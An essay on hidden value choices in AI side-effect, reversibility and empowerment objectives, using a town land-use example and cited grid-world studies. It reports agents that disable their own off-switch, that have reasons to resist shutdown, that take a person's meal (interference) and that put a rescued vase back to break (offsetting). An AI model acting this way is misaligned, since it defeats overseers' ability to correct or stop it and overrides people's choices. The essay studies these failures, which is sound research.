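# Value judgments hidden in reversibility, option-value and empowerment objectives

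## How objectives that preserve options work, and why they look neutral

An option-preserving objective is a goal for an artificial intelligence (AI) system that scores each action by what remains possible afterward. The system has to keep its actions reversible, keep many future goals within reach, or increase what people can bring about, but the designer does not specify which outcomes are good. The oldest line of this work began in 2005 as a theory of how animals and robots might choose what to do when they have no set task. Since the late 2010s, AI safety researchers have developed related objectives to guard against damage that nobody thought to forbid.

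Objectives that preserve options are attractive partly because people disagree about what is good, and a system that only kept possibilities open would seem to take no side. But computing such an objective requires choices that people also disagree about: what to compare the system's actions with, which possibilities to count and how much weight to give each, how far ahead to look, and whose possibilities to consider.

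### What the designer cannot list

Most of the proposals come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number that the designer attaches to outcomes. If a designer rewards a robot only for carrying a box across a room and a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot has no reason to go round it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the vase to introduce the problem of side effects, meaning disruptions that the task did not require. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but other tasks need other penalties, such as one for a virus-removal program that deletes files it should leave alone, and the list has no natural end.

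Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the reward into two parts. The first concerns the task, and designers tend to get it roughly right because they are thinking about it. The second concerns how the system should treat its surroundings whatever the task, and it would have to cover everything that could go wrong. The usual workaround relies on an observation they credit to Shah and colleagues, that people have already arranged most of their surroundings to suit themselves. If so, "don't change much" is a crude but usable substitute for the missing second part.

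Krakovna and colleagues use the example of making an omelette to explain why a designer might penalize irreversible acts rather than forbid them. A rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid breaking the eggs, however much someone wanted the omelette. A penalty is more flexible because the designer can weigh it against the reward. It can be large enough that the robot goes around the vase, which takes a little longer, but small enough that the robot still makes the omelette.

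The same worry now arises for language-model agents, which edit files, send messages and call other software on a user's behalf. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts their actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those that an agent can undo exactly, those that it can only compensate for with some loss, and those that nothing can repair. If a user changes the instructions halfway through a job, actions in the last two classes cause losses that can be removed only by changing the tools, not by improving the model or prompt. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) also proposes reversibility classes for agents, and cites the work of Krakovna and colleagues. AI companies' guidance now includes the idea too. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic writes that humanity need not get everything about the transition to powerful AI right but does need to "avoid irrecoverable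 mistakes". OpenAI writes in *our approach to the model spec* that agents should fill in missing details on their own "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

### Reversibility, option value and empowerment

The proposals are easier to compare with a small example, in which an AI system plans the use of a piece of land owned by a town. The land can be Wood, Fields or Housing, and it starts as Wood. The town can turn Wood into Fields or Housing in 1 year. It can turn Fields into Housing in 1 year, or back into Wood in 60 years. Housing is permanent. If no one changes the land, it stays as it is.

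The basic quantity is reachability, which measures how easily one can get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues define it as

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is $\gamma^N$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $N$ is the number of steps that the best plan $\pi$ needs to get from $x$ to $y$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over chance events, but the town has none. Reachability is 1 for the state you are already in and 0 for a state you can never reach. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, the 60-year return from Fields to Wood has reachability $0.99^{60}\approx 0.55$.

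| From | To Wood | To Fields | To Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fields | 0.55 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Housing | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Reversibility objectives use only one column of this table. They penalise the system by 1 minus the reachability of the state it should be able to return to, here the Wood. The penalty is 0.45 for clearing the land for Fields and 1 for building Housing. Without discounting, the penalty for Fields would be zero, because the town can eventually return to the Wood.

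If a penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to its starting state, every irreversible act gets the same maximum penalty, so breaking one vase is penalized as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a small grid world where an agent must push a box out of its way. Whichever way the box goes, the agent ends up on the far side and can never restore the exact starting position. The agent therefore gets the same penalty for pushing the box to the side, where it can still be moved, as for pushing it into a corner, where it is stuck for good.

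Option value, as a family of objectives, repairs this by looking at the whole table. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with a baseline, the state of affairs with which the system compares the result of its action. If $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ the baseline and $n$ the number of states, the penalty is

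$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big)$$

Take the Wood as baseline. For Fields, the town loses $1-0.547=0.453$ of the reachability of Wood. It gains 0.01 on Fields, which the formula counts as zero, and neither gains nor loses on Housing:

$$\frac{(1-0.99^{60})+0+0}{3}\approx 0.15$$

For Housing, the town loses all access to Wood and to Fields:

$$\frac{1+0.99+0}{3}\approx 0.66$$

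Building is now about four times as bad as clearing, where the plain reversibility penalty made it about twice as bad.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaces reaching states, a narrow kind of goal, with arbitrary reward functions. In its method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, separate from the task, and the objective tracks how attainable they are. For each auxiliary goal, the agent compares how well it could pursue that goal after the action with how well it could have pursued it after doing nothing. It adds up the sizes of these differences, divides by its total ability to pursue the goals after doing nothing so that the units don't matter, and subtracts the result from the task reward. The agent is therefore penalized for gaining ability as well as for losing it. Relative reachability is a special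 case with one auxiliary goal per state and only losses counted.

Empowerment has a separate origin, in information theory. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, begin with a homely question: is it better to own a corkscrew or not? Most people say yes without having a bottle to open. They prefer to be prepared, and empowerment is an attempt to measure preparedness. Formally it is a channel capacity, the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about its own later observations:

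$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Here $A$ is the action, or a sequence of actions, $S$ is what the agent later senses, and $I$ is how much information one gives about the other. The maximum is taken over all the ways the agent might choose its actions, so the score depends on what the agent could do, not on what it will do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe the quantity as the options "available and visible" to an organism. An effect that the agent cannot perceive adds nothing to the score.

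When chance plays no part, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Looking one year ahead, the town can reach three land uses from Wood, which gives $\log_2 3\approx 1.58$ bits. It can reach two from Fields, which gives 1 bit, and only Housing from Housing, which gives 0 bits. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to an agent's death. That seems too harsh for Housing, because the zero comes from how the model describes the world. A model that included what people do inside the houses would give a different number.

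An agent that maximises its own empowerment looks after itself. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, therefore had robots take account of the empowerment of the humans they work with as well. Even so, counting distinguishable outcomes is an odd way to measure what a person can achieve, and the most recent rival starts from that complaint. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define goal-attainment power, a measure of how many possible goals a person could attain, and how reliably. A goal is any set of states the person might want. For each goal $g$ the system estimates $C^g$, the discounted probability that the person would attain it, using a model of how people behave, mistakes included. The person's power is then

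$$I=\log_2\sum_{g}\left(C^{g}\right)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which rewards reliability. Heitzig and Potham favour 2. With an exponent of 2, someone who is certain to achieve whichever of two outcomes they pick scores 1 bit, while someone with a 50% chance of achieving whichever of four outcomes they pick scores 0. If the three land uses are the goals and a single planner who makes no mistakes decides for the town, Wood scores 1.57 bits, Fields 1.19 and Housing 0.

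Heitzig and Potham's measure differs from empowerment when people make mistakes. A robot that maximised a person's empowerment would offer as many choices as it could, but under their measure a very long menu lowers the score because people start to choose wrongly. Their measure also gives the robot a reason to double-check. In one of their worked cases, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a human who makes mistakes 10% of the time, the best policy is to ask for confirmation once before carrying out an irreversible order.

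### The general formula

Krakovna and colleagues noticed that relative reachability and AUP share a form, and Lindner and colleagues found that most proposals for penalising side effects fit a similar scheme. Written out, the system maximises

$$r-\beta\sum_{x} w_x\, f\big(V_x(s')-V_x(s)\big)$$

that is, the task reward minus a scale factor times a weighted sum of changes in what is attainable. Every symbol after $r$ is a setting that somebody has to choose.

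| Symbol | In words | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| $r$ | the task reward | whatever the council asked for |
| $\beta$ | the scale factor: how much task reward one unit of lost options is worth | still open |
| $s'$ | the baseline | the land as Wood |
| $x$ | the goals whose attainability counts | having Wood, having Fields, having Housing |
| $V_x$ | how well goal $x$ is attainable from a state, for some particular agent and over some span of time | reachability for the town at 0.99 a year |
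| $w_x$ | the weight of goal $x$ | one third each |
| $f$ | the treatment of gains and losses | losses count, gains count as zero |

The scale factor $\beta$ alone can determine what the system does. Suppose the council has asked for revenue, the task reward is 1 for Housing, 0.5 for Fields and 0 for leaving the Wood alone, and the penalty is applied once. The system builds Housing if $\beta$ is below about 0.98, clears the land for Fields if it is between 0.98 and about 3.3, and leaves the Wood alone if it is higher. Turner and colleagues suggest loosely interpreting their version of this number as the designer's belief about how far the task reward might be wrong. That interpretation is sensible, but it doesn't determine which value the council should use.

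Empowerment and goal-attainment power, in their plain form, need neither a task reward nor a baseline. The system chooses actions that lead to states with higher scores. The designer must still choose which outcomes count as distinct, how to add them up, how far ahead to look, and whose abilities to measure.

### The case for these objectives

Each measure above ranks Wood first and Housing last based on travel times between states, without any judgment about the value of trees. Someone who wanted the land for farming could run the same calculation as someone who wanted it for walks. Defenders of these objectives have much more to say for them than this.

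Turner and colleagues argue that goals are correlated because the same damage can interfere with many of them. Spilled paint on a factory floor interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine makes it harder to produce anything the machine could have made. So an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a broad set of goals will usually preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if the right one is missing from the set and nobody yet knows what it is. The designers can then notice a mistake in the reward and correct it while the correction still helps. The argument depends on how strongly goals correlate, which is an empirical question. Experiments by Turner and colleagues with randomly generated goals in small grid worlds give it some support.

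Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, turned the argument into a theorem. They imagine an assistant that does not know its true goal and has only a probability distribution over goals. At some later time, which it cannot influence, a human reveals the goal. The best thing for the assistant to do in the meantime is to maximise a sum of two terms: the reward it expects on average before the revelation, and its expected ability, at the moment of the revelation, to pursue whichever goal it hears. If the chance of learning the goal is the same number $p$ at every step, the rule becomes very simple. Each state is worth

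$$(1-p)\times\text{average reward}+p\times\text{average attainable value}$$

and the assistant discounts the future by $(1-p)\gamma$ per step. A driver without a passenger who waits where several likely trips could begin is doing roughly this.

Suppose the town's residents are equally likely to turn out to want Wood, Fields or Housing. Each land use then has the same average reward, so only the second term separates them. If having the right land use from now on counts as 1, the average attainable value for each land use is the average of its row in the reachability table: 0.993 for Wood, 0.846 for Fields and 0.333 for Housing. Fields falls short of Wood by 0.15 and Housing by 0.66. These shortfalls match the relative reachability penalties, apart from the small gains that measure ignores. Option preservation can therefore follow from ordinary expected value when one expects to learn more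 later, without anyone adding it to the system as an extra value. I think this is the best argument for the approach.

The distribution over goals is still an input, and treating the goals as equally likely was a choice. If nine in ten residents were sure to want houses, the first term would no longer produce a tie.

Salge and colleagues make a corresponding claim for empowerment, which they call the AI Empowerment Hypothesis. It says that a motivation that refers to no task produces behaviour that helps with a range of tasks. They want the measure to apply in the same way to money in a bank account, social rank among chimpanzees and sugar around a bacterium. They also note an exception, which is that a system that maximises empowerment will not go to the state people want if that state has little empowerment.

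For years the evidence for the hypothesis consisted mostly of demonstrations. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) now proves part of it. In worlds with a finite list of states, where later rewards favour no state in advance, a state's empowerment gives a lower bound on how well an agent starting there can adapt to a reward it learns afterwards. A state with higher empowerment can still allow worse adaptation, as one of the paper's examples shows. In continuous worlds, or where some states are more likely to matter than others, an agent can have arbitrarily high empowerment and almost no ability to adapt. People's interests favour some states over others, so the proof covers the less realistic case.

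Salge and Polani also point out that even lawyers dispute what "harm" means in particular cases, and that a robot with different senses and a different body has little chance of learning its meaning from a written rule. A robot can compute empowerment from its own model of what its actions do, without having to define words like "harm". The forum essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* goes further and treats an AI that optimises only for the empowerment of others as the pure form of friendly AI.

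Other defenders claim only that these objectives require few values, rather than none. Victoria Krakovna, interviewed on the research podcast AXRP, described work on side effects as "minimalistic value alignment". Specifying everything people want is hard, and it may be easier to capture a rough rule about what they don't want, such as turning the Earth into paperclips. In the same interview, Krakovna doubted that a measure could be both useful and free of values.

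Heitzig and Potham go further, with the working hypothesis that a "completely goal-agnostic" approach is enough to make an AI system both safe and useful. The system needs only a model of how people would act if they had various goals, and a set of possible goals broad enough that every state of the world belongs to at least one of them. It never guesses what a particular person wants. In the first version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham concluded that such an objective "might" be beneficial and safer than maximising utility directly. The 2026 paper also openly lists six "normative parameters", including the discount factors and the aversion to inequality between people, so an objective can evidently be agnostic about goals and still contain norms.

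### Three meanings of "neutral"

That last point suggests that the word "neutral" is being used for several different claims. Political philosophers ran into the same problem when they asked whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ways of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguish neutrality in the consequences of state action from a rule against using ideals of the good life to justify that action. AI objectives require a third notion of neutrality, which concerns what goes into the formula.

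Neutrality of input means that nobody has put values into the objective. Salge and colleagues' "task-independent" and Heitzig and Potham's "goal-agnostic" are both claims of this kind. We can check such a claim by asking whether each setting comes from something other than somebody's view of what matters. The town's seemingly neutral weights of one third each depend on treating the land as having exactly three uses. If Wood were split into old forest and young plantation, the weights would change.

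Neutrality of effect means that the objective does not favour one way of life over another in practice. The forum post *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* calls for an optimisation process that can serve many values without systematically advantaging some, and proposes adapting the mathematics of AUP to test for this. In the town, a resident who wants the Wood gets it without penalty, while a family who wants a house faces a penalty of 0.66. This looks like unequal treatment, but the defence is that the family could still have its house next year, while the Wood, once lost, could never be brought back for the resident.

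An objective has a neutral justification if the reasons for adopting it do not rely on any contested value. Turner and colleagues' argument is the natural candidate, because everyone who might be wrong about what they want, or might fail to state it properly, has a reason to keep corrections possible. An objective could pass this test and fail the other two. For example, the residents might all agree on a cautious rule that contains values and gives some of them more than others. Such agreement is easiest to imagine before anyone knows which resident they will be. The family waiting for a house already knows, and could accept the whole argument about uncertainty and still ask why they should bear the burden of waiting.

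## What the objective treats as the default

The family waiting for a house faces a penalty of 0.66 only because the system compares Housing with the Wood. If the council had already sold the land to a builder, houses would go up whatever the system did, and a system that used that outcome for comparison would count no loss. The trees and the family are the same in both cases, but the baseline, written $s'$ in the general formula, is different. Researchers have proposed four main ways of choosing it.

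### Four baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began work. The objective compares every later state with it, so it penalizes the agent even for changes the agent didn't cause. Turner and colleagues point out that these would include the movement of a clock's hands.

A designer who wants to leave such changes out can use inaction from the start as the default. The agent models a second history in which it takes a "no-op" (an action that does nothing) at every step, and compares the present with the same moment in that history. Whatever would have happened anyway appears in both histories and cancels out. But the agent is penalized for its own past actions as long as the two histories differ, which gives it a reason to undo their effects.

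Turner and colleagues introduced stepwise inaction to remove that reason. At each step, the agent compares acting with doing nothing from its current state. It is penalized for each act only once, because everything it did earlier becomes part of the default. But this comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a second later, and by the time it shatters, the default includes the broken vase. To catch such effects, the agent predicts what would happen after acting and after doing nothing, assuming it takes no further action in either case, and compares the results.

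Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world with one in which nobody managed to turn the AI on. To give that event a definite probability, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI must then keep the probabilities of a very long list of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, close to what they would be if the gas had blocked the signal. This default differs from one in which the AI is on but does nothing. If the town's planning system had never started, the council would have hired a human planner, whereas an idle system leaves the work undone. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that people whose machine failed to start would probably try again.

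Turner and colleagues remark that each baseline relies on a different assumption about how the world is arranged to suit the right goal, the one the designers should have specified. A designer who uses the starting state as the baseline assumes that this state is in good order. One who uses inaction from the start assumes that the processes already under way lead somewhere good, and one who uses stepwise inaction assumes that those processes, including the people among them, keep readjusting to whatever the agent does. Their remark does not cover the never-deployed baseline, but that baseline also requires an assumption, that the world was heading somewhere acceptable without the AI.

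### Taking a meal and undoing a rescue

Krakovna and colleagues built small grid worlds to find out what behaviour each baseline rewards. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. In Vase, the belt carries a vase that will break when it falls off the end, and the agent earns 50 points for removing it from the belt. Box is the world described earlier, where a box can get stuck in a corner.

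An agent practised each task for 10,000 episodes under every combination of baseline and measure, and the researchers averaged 20 runs. For each combination, they tried eight scale factors, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that gave the best behaviour by a standard hidden from the agent, so bad tuning is unlikely to explain the failures. With discounted relative reachability, the agent did the following.

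| Test | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | takes the person's meal off the belt | leaves the meal alone | leaves the meal alone |
| Vase | rescues the vase | rescues the vase, then puts it back to break | rescues the vase |
| Box | keeps the box movable | keeps the box movable | keeps the box movable |

In the Sushi environment, nobody can return to any state that contains the dish once the person has eaten it. An agent penalised for losing options relative to the starting state therefore takes the dish away from the person, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it usually had no reason to touch the dish. Adding the penalty lowered the score to 0. The plain reversibility penalty did not cause interference, but only because the agent could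 never restore the exact starting state and so received the maximum penalty whatever it did.

In Vase, the agent collects its 50 points and then puts the vase back on the belt, a behaviour called offsetting. In the baseline, where the agent does nothing, the vase breaks, so an intact vase incurs a penalty at every step. Here too, the agent without a penalty did well, scoring 0.98. Offsetting disappeared when the researchers turned discounting off and counted only losses. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so it then incurred no penalty and the agent had nothing to undo.

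Turner and colleagues made a similar comparison within AUP, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and five tests. AUP passed all five with the stepwise baseline. With inaction from the start as the baseline, it failed only the rescued-vase test. With the starting state as the baseline, it stopped a pallet that was on its way to a person and disabled its own off-switch. But in Krakovna and colleagues' version of the off-switch test, every agent penalized relative to the starting state left the switch alone. The two studies therefore agree about interference and offsetting but not about shutdown.

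After these results, stepwise inaction became the usual baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still adopts it for the same reasons, so that an agent is penalized once for each act and not at all for inaction. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) objects that measures of this kind work only in simple settings such as grid worlds, partly because the agent has to observe the whole state. That is a good reason to doubt that the successes will carry over to larger worlds. The failures are harder to dismiss because they follow from which quantities the agent subtracts, and a richer world would not change that.

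Krakovna and colleagues expect that an agent maximising its own empowerment, an objective with no baseline, would also interfere with other people's irreversible acts, because those acts narrow what the agent can bring about. They do not know how to define an empowerment measure that avoids this.

### When doing nothing does harm

An agent can safely stand still in all these worlds, but the driver of a moving car cannot. Krakovna and colleagues note that doing nothing at almost any moment on a winding road leads to a crash, so under stepwise inaction the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues add that inaction from the start is no safer if the agent took over from a human while the car was moving. They also fault the way the agent looks ahead, because an agent considering a jump must assess it as if it could do nothing afterward, not even prepare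 to land.

The obvious fix is to choose a better default. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road", and Lindner and colleagues suggest a policy that experts know to be safe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related reference point proposed by Kosoy, which is how well an agent would do if it always handed the decision to a human. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing the risks of AI agents' actions relative to a null action or a "contractually identified" one, which lets the parties to a contract settle what counts as doing nothing.

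These repairs bring in a standard of proper conduct. In a discussion under *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), Victoria Krakovna rejected that role for the baseline, writing that it indicates "what happens by default" and is not meant to indicate what should happen. A baseline in which the car follows the road does indicate what should happen. Few people would object to that rule for cars, but a planning office has no equally obvious rule to follow.

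An example with a door shows a different weakness. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. Under stepwise inaction, the agent foresees the broken vase when it opens the door and is penalized then. Once it is outside, the default includes the open door and the coming breakage. Closing the door would save the vase but would not remove the earlier penalty, so the agent leaves it open. The post also describes an agent that accelerates toward a red light with a pedestrian on the crossing. It was already penalized for the collision when it accelerated, so it now has no incentive to brake.

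The agent ought to undo the opening of the door and ought not to undo the rescue of the vase from the belt, and stepwise inaction removes the incentive for both. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, go back to inaction from the start for this reason. In their method, the agent expects that after its present task it will get another, drawn at random from all possible goal states, and it earns an extra reward according to how quickly it could complete that one. By itself this would bring interference back, since a person who eats the sushi rules out any future task involving it. So the agent imagines a reference agent that has done nothing since the start. Both set out for the new goal, and the reward arrives only when both have reached it:

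$$\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}$$

Here $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps to goal $i$ from the agent's current state, and $N_i(s')$ is the number from the reference agent's. If the reference agent can never reach the goal, the goal gives no reward whatever the agent does, so the agent is indifferent to it. The baseline therefore filters out losses that would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in deterministic environments, an agent with no task can never gain by departing from the baseline. In Sushi, the version without a reference agent took the meal in every episode, and the version with one never did. When a neural network estimated the rewards, the agent took the meal an average of 0.64 times per episode without a reference agent and 0.05 times with one.

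This agent closes the door because it keeps comparing the house with one in which the vase is whole. To stop it from putting the rescued vase back on the belt, the designer has to reward it for every moment the vase is safe, rather than once for the rescue. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent the undoing may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm that comes after the task is complete. They add that many tasks have no single finished state to reward, and that an agent rewarded for as long as the task stays done has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that offsetting remains unsolved, and suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of completing the task from all other effects, so that the agent could undo only those other effects.

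Another problem with this baseline is that it still counts changes the system made long ago. Naiff and Goel (2023) warn in *Low-impact agency* that an agent can do severe harm by reversing such changes, because people have since made decisions that depend on those changes. A system that cleared the town's Wood for Fields twenty years ago would still have a reason to evict the farmers and replant.

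### The town after a sale

Suppose the council has signed a contract with a builder, and houses will cover the land within the year unless somebody steps in. A farmers' cooperative asks the system to clear the Wood for Fields instead. If the system compares the result with the starting state, the penalty is about 0.15, as before. With inaction from the start, the baseline is Housing, from which the town can reach neither Wood nor Fields. There is no access to either left to lose, and the only loss is that Housing is now a year away:

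$$\frac{0+0+(1-0.99)}{3}\approx 0.003$$

The penalty has fallen by a factor of about 45. If Fields earn a task reward of 0.5 and the other uses earn nothing, the council would need a scale factor above 150 to stop the clearing, where 3.3 was enough before the sale. Saving the Wood also costs 0.003, for the same reason. So an objective that ranked Wood well ahead of Fields now gives them the same score, because of a signature. (A measure that also penalised gains, as AUP does, would charge about 0.67 for saving the Wood.)

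With the starting state as the baseline, the error is the opposite. The system would be penalized 0.66 for houses it had no part in building, and it could reduce the penalty to zero by blocking the sale. The family's house is then in the same position as the sushi on the belt. If the system arranged the sale itself and uses the stepwise inaction baseline, it incurs a penalty of about 0.66 when it signs and none when the builders arrive, and it gets no credit for cancelling in between.

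All this assumes that the system knows what would have happened. An appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes a hypothetical room where a person comes in and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not interfere when this happens, but it should still avoid breaking the vase the other nine times. To do both, it must compare its actions with what the person was going to do on that particular occasion. According to the appendix, nobody knows how to make this possible outside a simulation.

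Averaging reachability over the possibilities before calculating the penalty gives strange results. If the council has a 50% chance of selling, the average reachability of the Wood in the default is 0.5. Clearing the land for Fields leaves it at 0.55, so clearing doesn't seem to make the Wood less reachable. The total penalty is about 0.002, which is less than if the sale were certain. Calculating the penalty for each case and then averaging gives 0.077.

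### What the default favours

An objective that compares outcomes with the starting state favors the status quo, and one that compares them with inaction favors current trends. The usual justification, mentioned earlier, is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. This holds for a vase in a living room, because its owner put it there, but it is less convincing for a town, where some residents arranged things and others had to live with the result. The blog post *Reverse reparations and status quo bias* (2014) makes this complaint about the debate over reparations for Black Americans, tracing many of the arguments against them to the habit of measuring every proposal against the status quo.

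A baseline also gives an advantage to whoever acts last before the system starts. A builder who wants the town's land could clear the Wood the night before launch, cutting the starting-state penalty for Housing from 0.66 to 0.52. If the system uses an inaction baseline, the builder could remove the penalty altogether by signing a contract instead.

Both forms of inaction also build in a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. In the future-tasks paper, Krakovna and colleagues accept that the default can have bad outcomes, but they don't count these as side effects because the agent doesn't cause them. In the town, the agent is penalized 0.66 for building the houses and nothing for letting a builder put up the same houses. Armstrong and Levinstein give a starker example, an asteroid on course for Earth. A low-impact AI asked to aim a laser at it would refuse, because deflecting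 the asteroid would change the world enormously. Their workaround uses two AIs that each calculate one coordinate of the aim. Each AI optimizes only for the case in which the other is switched off and the laser would miss, so its own answer counts as low-impact. This works only because people have already decided that they want this particular default overturned.

Formal definitions of harm can have the same dependence. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), whether a decision harms someone depends on a baseline decision that would have left the person unharmed. (Tests of harm to bystanders likewise need a reference policy.)

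A preference for the default may be just a prejudice. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. One of its examples is a survey of California electricity customers, some used to a reliable supply and some to an unreliable one, who all chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of each group picked what they already had, and fewer than 6% picked what the other group had. To detect the bias, Bostrom and Ord ask people who oppose a change in some quantity to consider a change in the opposite direction. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) explains that people who reject both changes then need to explain why the present amount should happen to be the best one.

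Relative reachability does rather well on this test. The penalty is 0.15 for a town that starts with Wood and switches to Fields, but only 0.003 for a town that starts with Fields and switches to Wood, once the trees have grown. The difference comes from the 60 years of regrowth, not from which land use came first. A measure that treated gains and losses alike would give a penalty of about 0.15 in either direction, which is the pattern the test is meant to expose.

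A trend is harder to defend as a default. If the region's woodland shrinks by 2% a year, a system under Armstrong and Levinstein's measure departs from the baseline whether it slows the loss to 1% or speeds it up to 3%, so someone would have to explain why 2% is the right rate.

Nebel lists reasons that can justify keeping things as they are, such as the cost of changing and uncertainty about the alternative. The penalty for clearing the Wood rests on both. Critics of status quo bias think it is a mistake to judge harmful omissions less severely than harmful acts, but the zero penalty for letting the builder proceed has little else to support it. Nebel also argues that it can be rational to favour valuable things because they already exist. That might justify keeping this Wood even if the town could have an equally good one elsewhere, but a system would have to know which existing things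 are valuable to apply this principle. Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test applies in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they overlooked one way of passing it.

### The case for having a default

The best defence of a default is based on responsibility, not on the default being good. An agent that is held responsible for every loss of options has a reason to manage everything, like the agent that took the meal in every episode. A planning system of that kind would have grounds to stop residents felling their own trees or closing their shops. Preventing this requires separating the system's effects from everyone else's, and a natural way to do that is to compare what happens with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. In the discussion under her post, Krakovna says that if someone dies while an agent is undeployed, the death is not the agent's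 responsibility. That seems right for a machine nobody has switched on. But people hold lifeguards and drivers responsible for what they let happen because of the job they have taken on, and an AI system put in charge of something may be more like a lifeguard.

Predictability is another reason. Residents can sign leases and plant orchards if they know that the system will leave alone whatever nobody asked it to change. This favours inaction over the starting state as the default, and it also favours a short memory, given what Naiff and Goel say about undoing old changes. Keeping to a default also respects what other people are already doing. The person at the end of the belt chose to eat the sushi, and the council chose to sell. A system that overrode such choices to keep more options open would replace their judgment with its own.

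These reasons are strong when the default is something people decided and were entitled to decide. They don't support letting the asteroid hit or the wind break the vase, because nobody chose those outcomes. They also depend on how the decision was made. If the council sold the Wood after an open vote, the system has good reason to treat the houses as settled. It has much less reason to do so if the mayor sold the Wood to a relative at half price, but the penalty for clearing the land is 0.003 in both cases.

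## Which goals and differences count as options

The two sales get the same penalty because the model of the town records only the current land use, not votes or the price the mayor charged a relative. An option-preserving objective can protect something only if the world model represents it separately from the alternatives and at least one of the tracked goals depends on it. Designers choose the representation and the goals before the system calculates anything, and changing either can reverse the result even if the baseline and the scale factor stay the same.

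### What the model can tell apart

Suppose the Wood is four hundred years old. In the three-state model, the plain reversibility penalty for clearing it is 0.45, since Wood can grow back in 60 years. In a model that distinguishes old forest from plantation, the regrown trees are a plantation, the town can never get back to old forest, and the penalty rises to 1, the same as for Housing. The penalties differ only because whoever built the second model thought the age of a wood was worth recording.

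If a modeller went further and recorded every leaf, no state would recur, and a walk through the Wood would get the maximum penalty. Lindner and colleagues describe a related problem in chaotic surroundings, where even a small movement eventually changes the weather. In a detailed model, every ordinary act then looks like a large departure from the baseline, so the agent does nothing. If the designer lowers the scale factor enough to let the agent move, the penalty may no longer stop it from causing a hurricane.

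Armstrong and Levinstein advise describing the world more coarsely. For example, an online shop that forecasts demand doesn't need to model each customer. Lindner and colleagues argue that chaos can still show up in the simpler description, because the weather is itself a coarse feature. They also argue that an advanced system might predict better if it changed its own features, and the designers would then lose control over the level of detail.

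In empowerment, this setting is the choice of sensors, because only outcomes that the agent can perceive count. Salge and colleagues map an agent's empowerment, looking five moves ahead, on each square of a grid world with a box in the middle. If the agent can push the box but cannot sense it, every square scores the same, as if there were no box. Adding a sensor for the box's position doesn't change what the agent's actions do, but the squares near the box now score highest, because the agent can distinguish the outcomes of different pushes. If the agent cannot push the box, the nearby squares score lower with or without the sensor, because the box is in the way.

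Sensing everything doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that remembers all its past actions can distinguish every sequence of actions from every other. All places then score the same, and the agent has no reason to go anywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so knowing and powerful that they had to act through limited humans. They leave open what the right resolution is. They also suggest that a designer who wants an agent to concentrate on changing its location could give it only a location sensor. This is sensible engineering, but it means a designer can give a supposedly task-independent agent a task by choosing what it senses.

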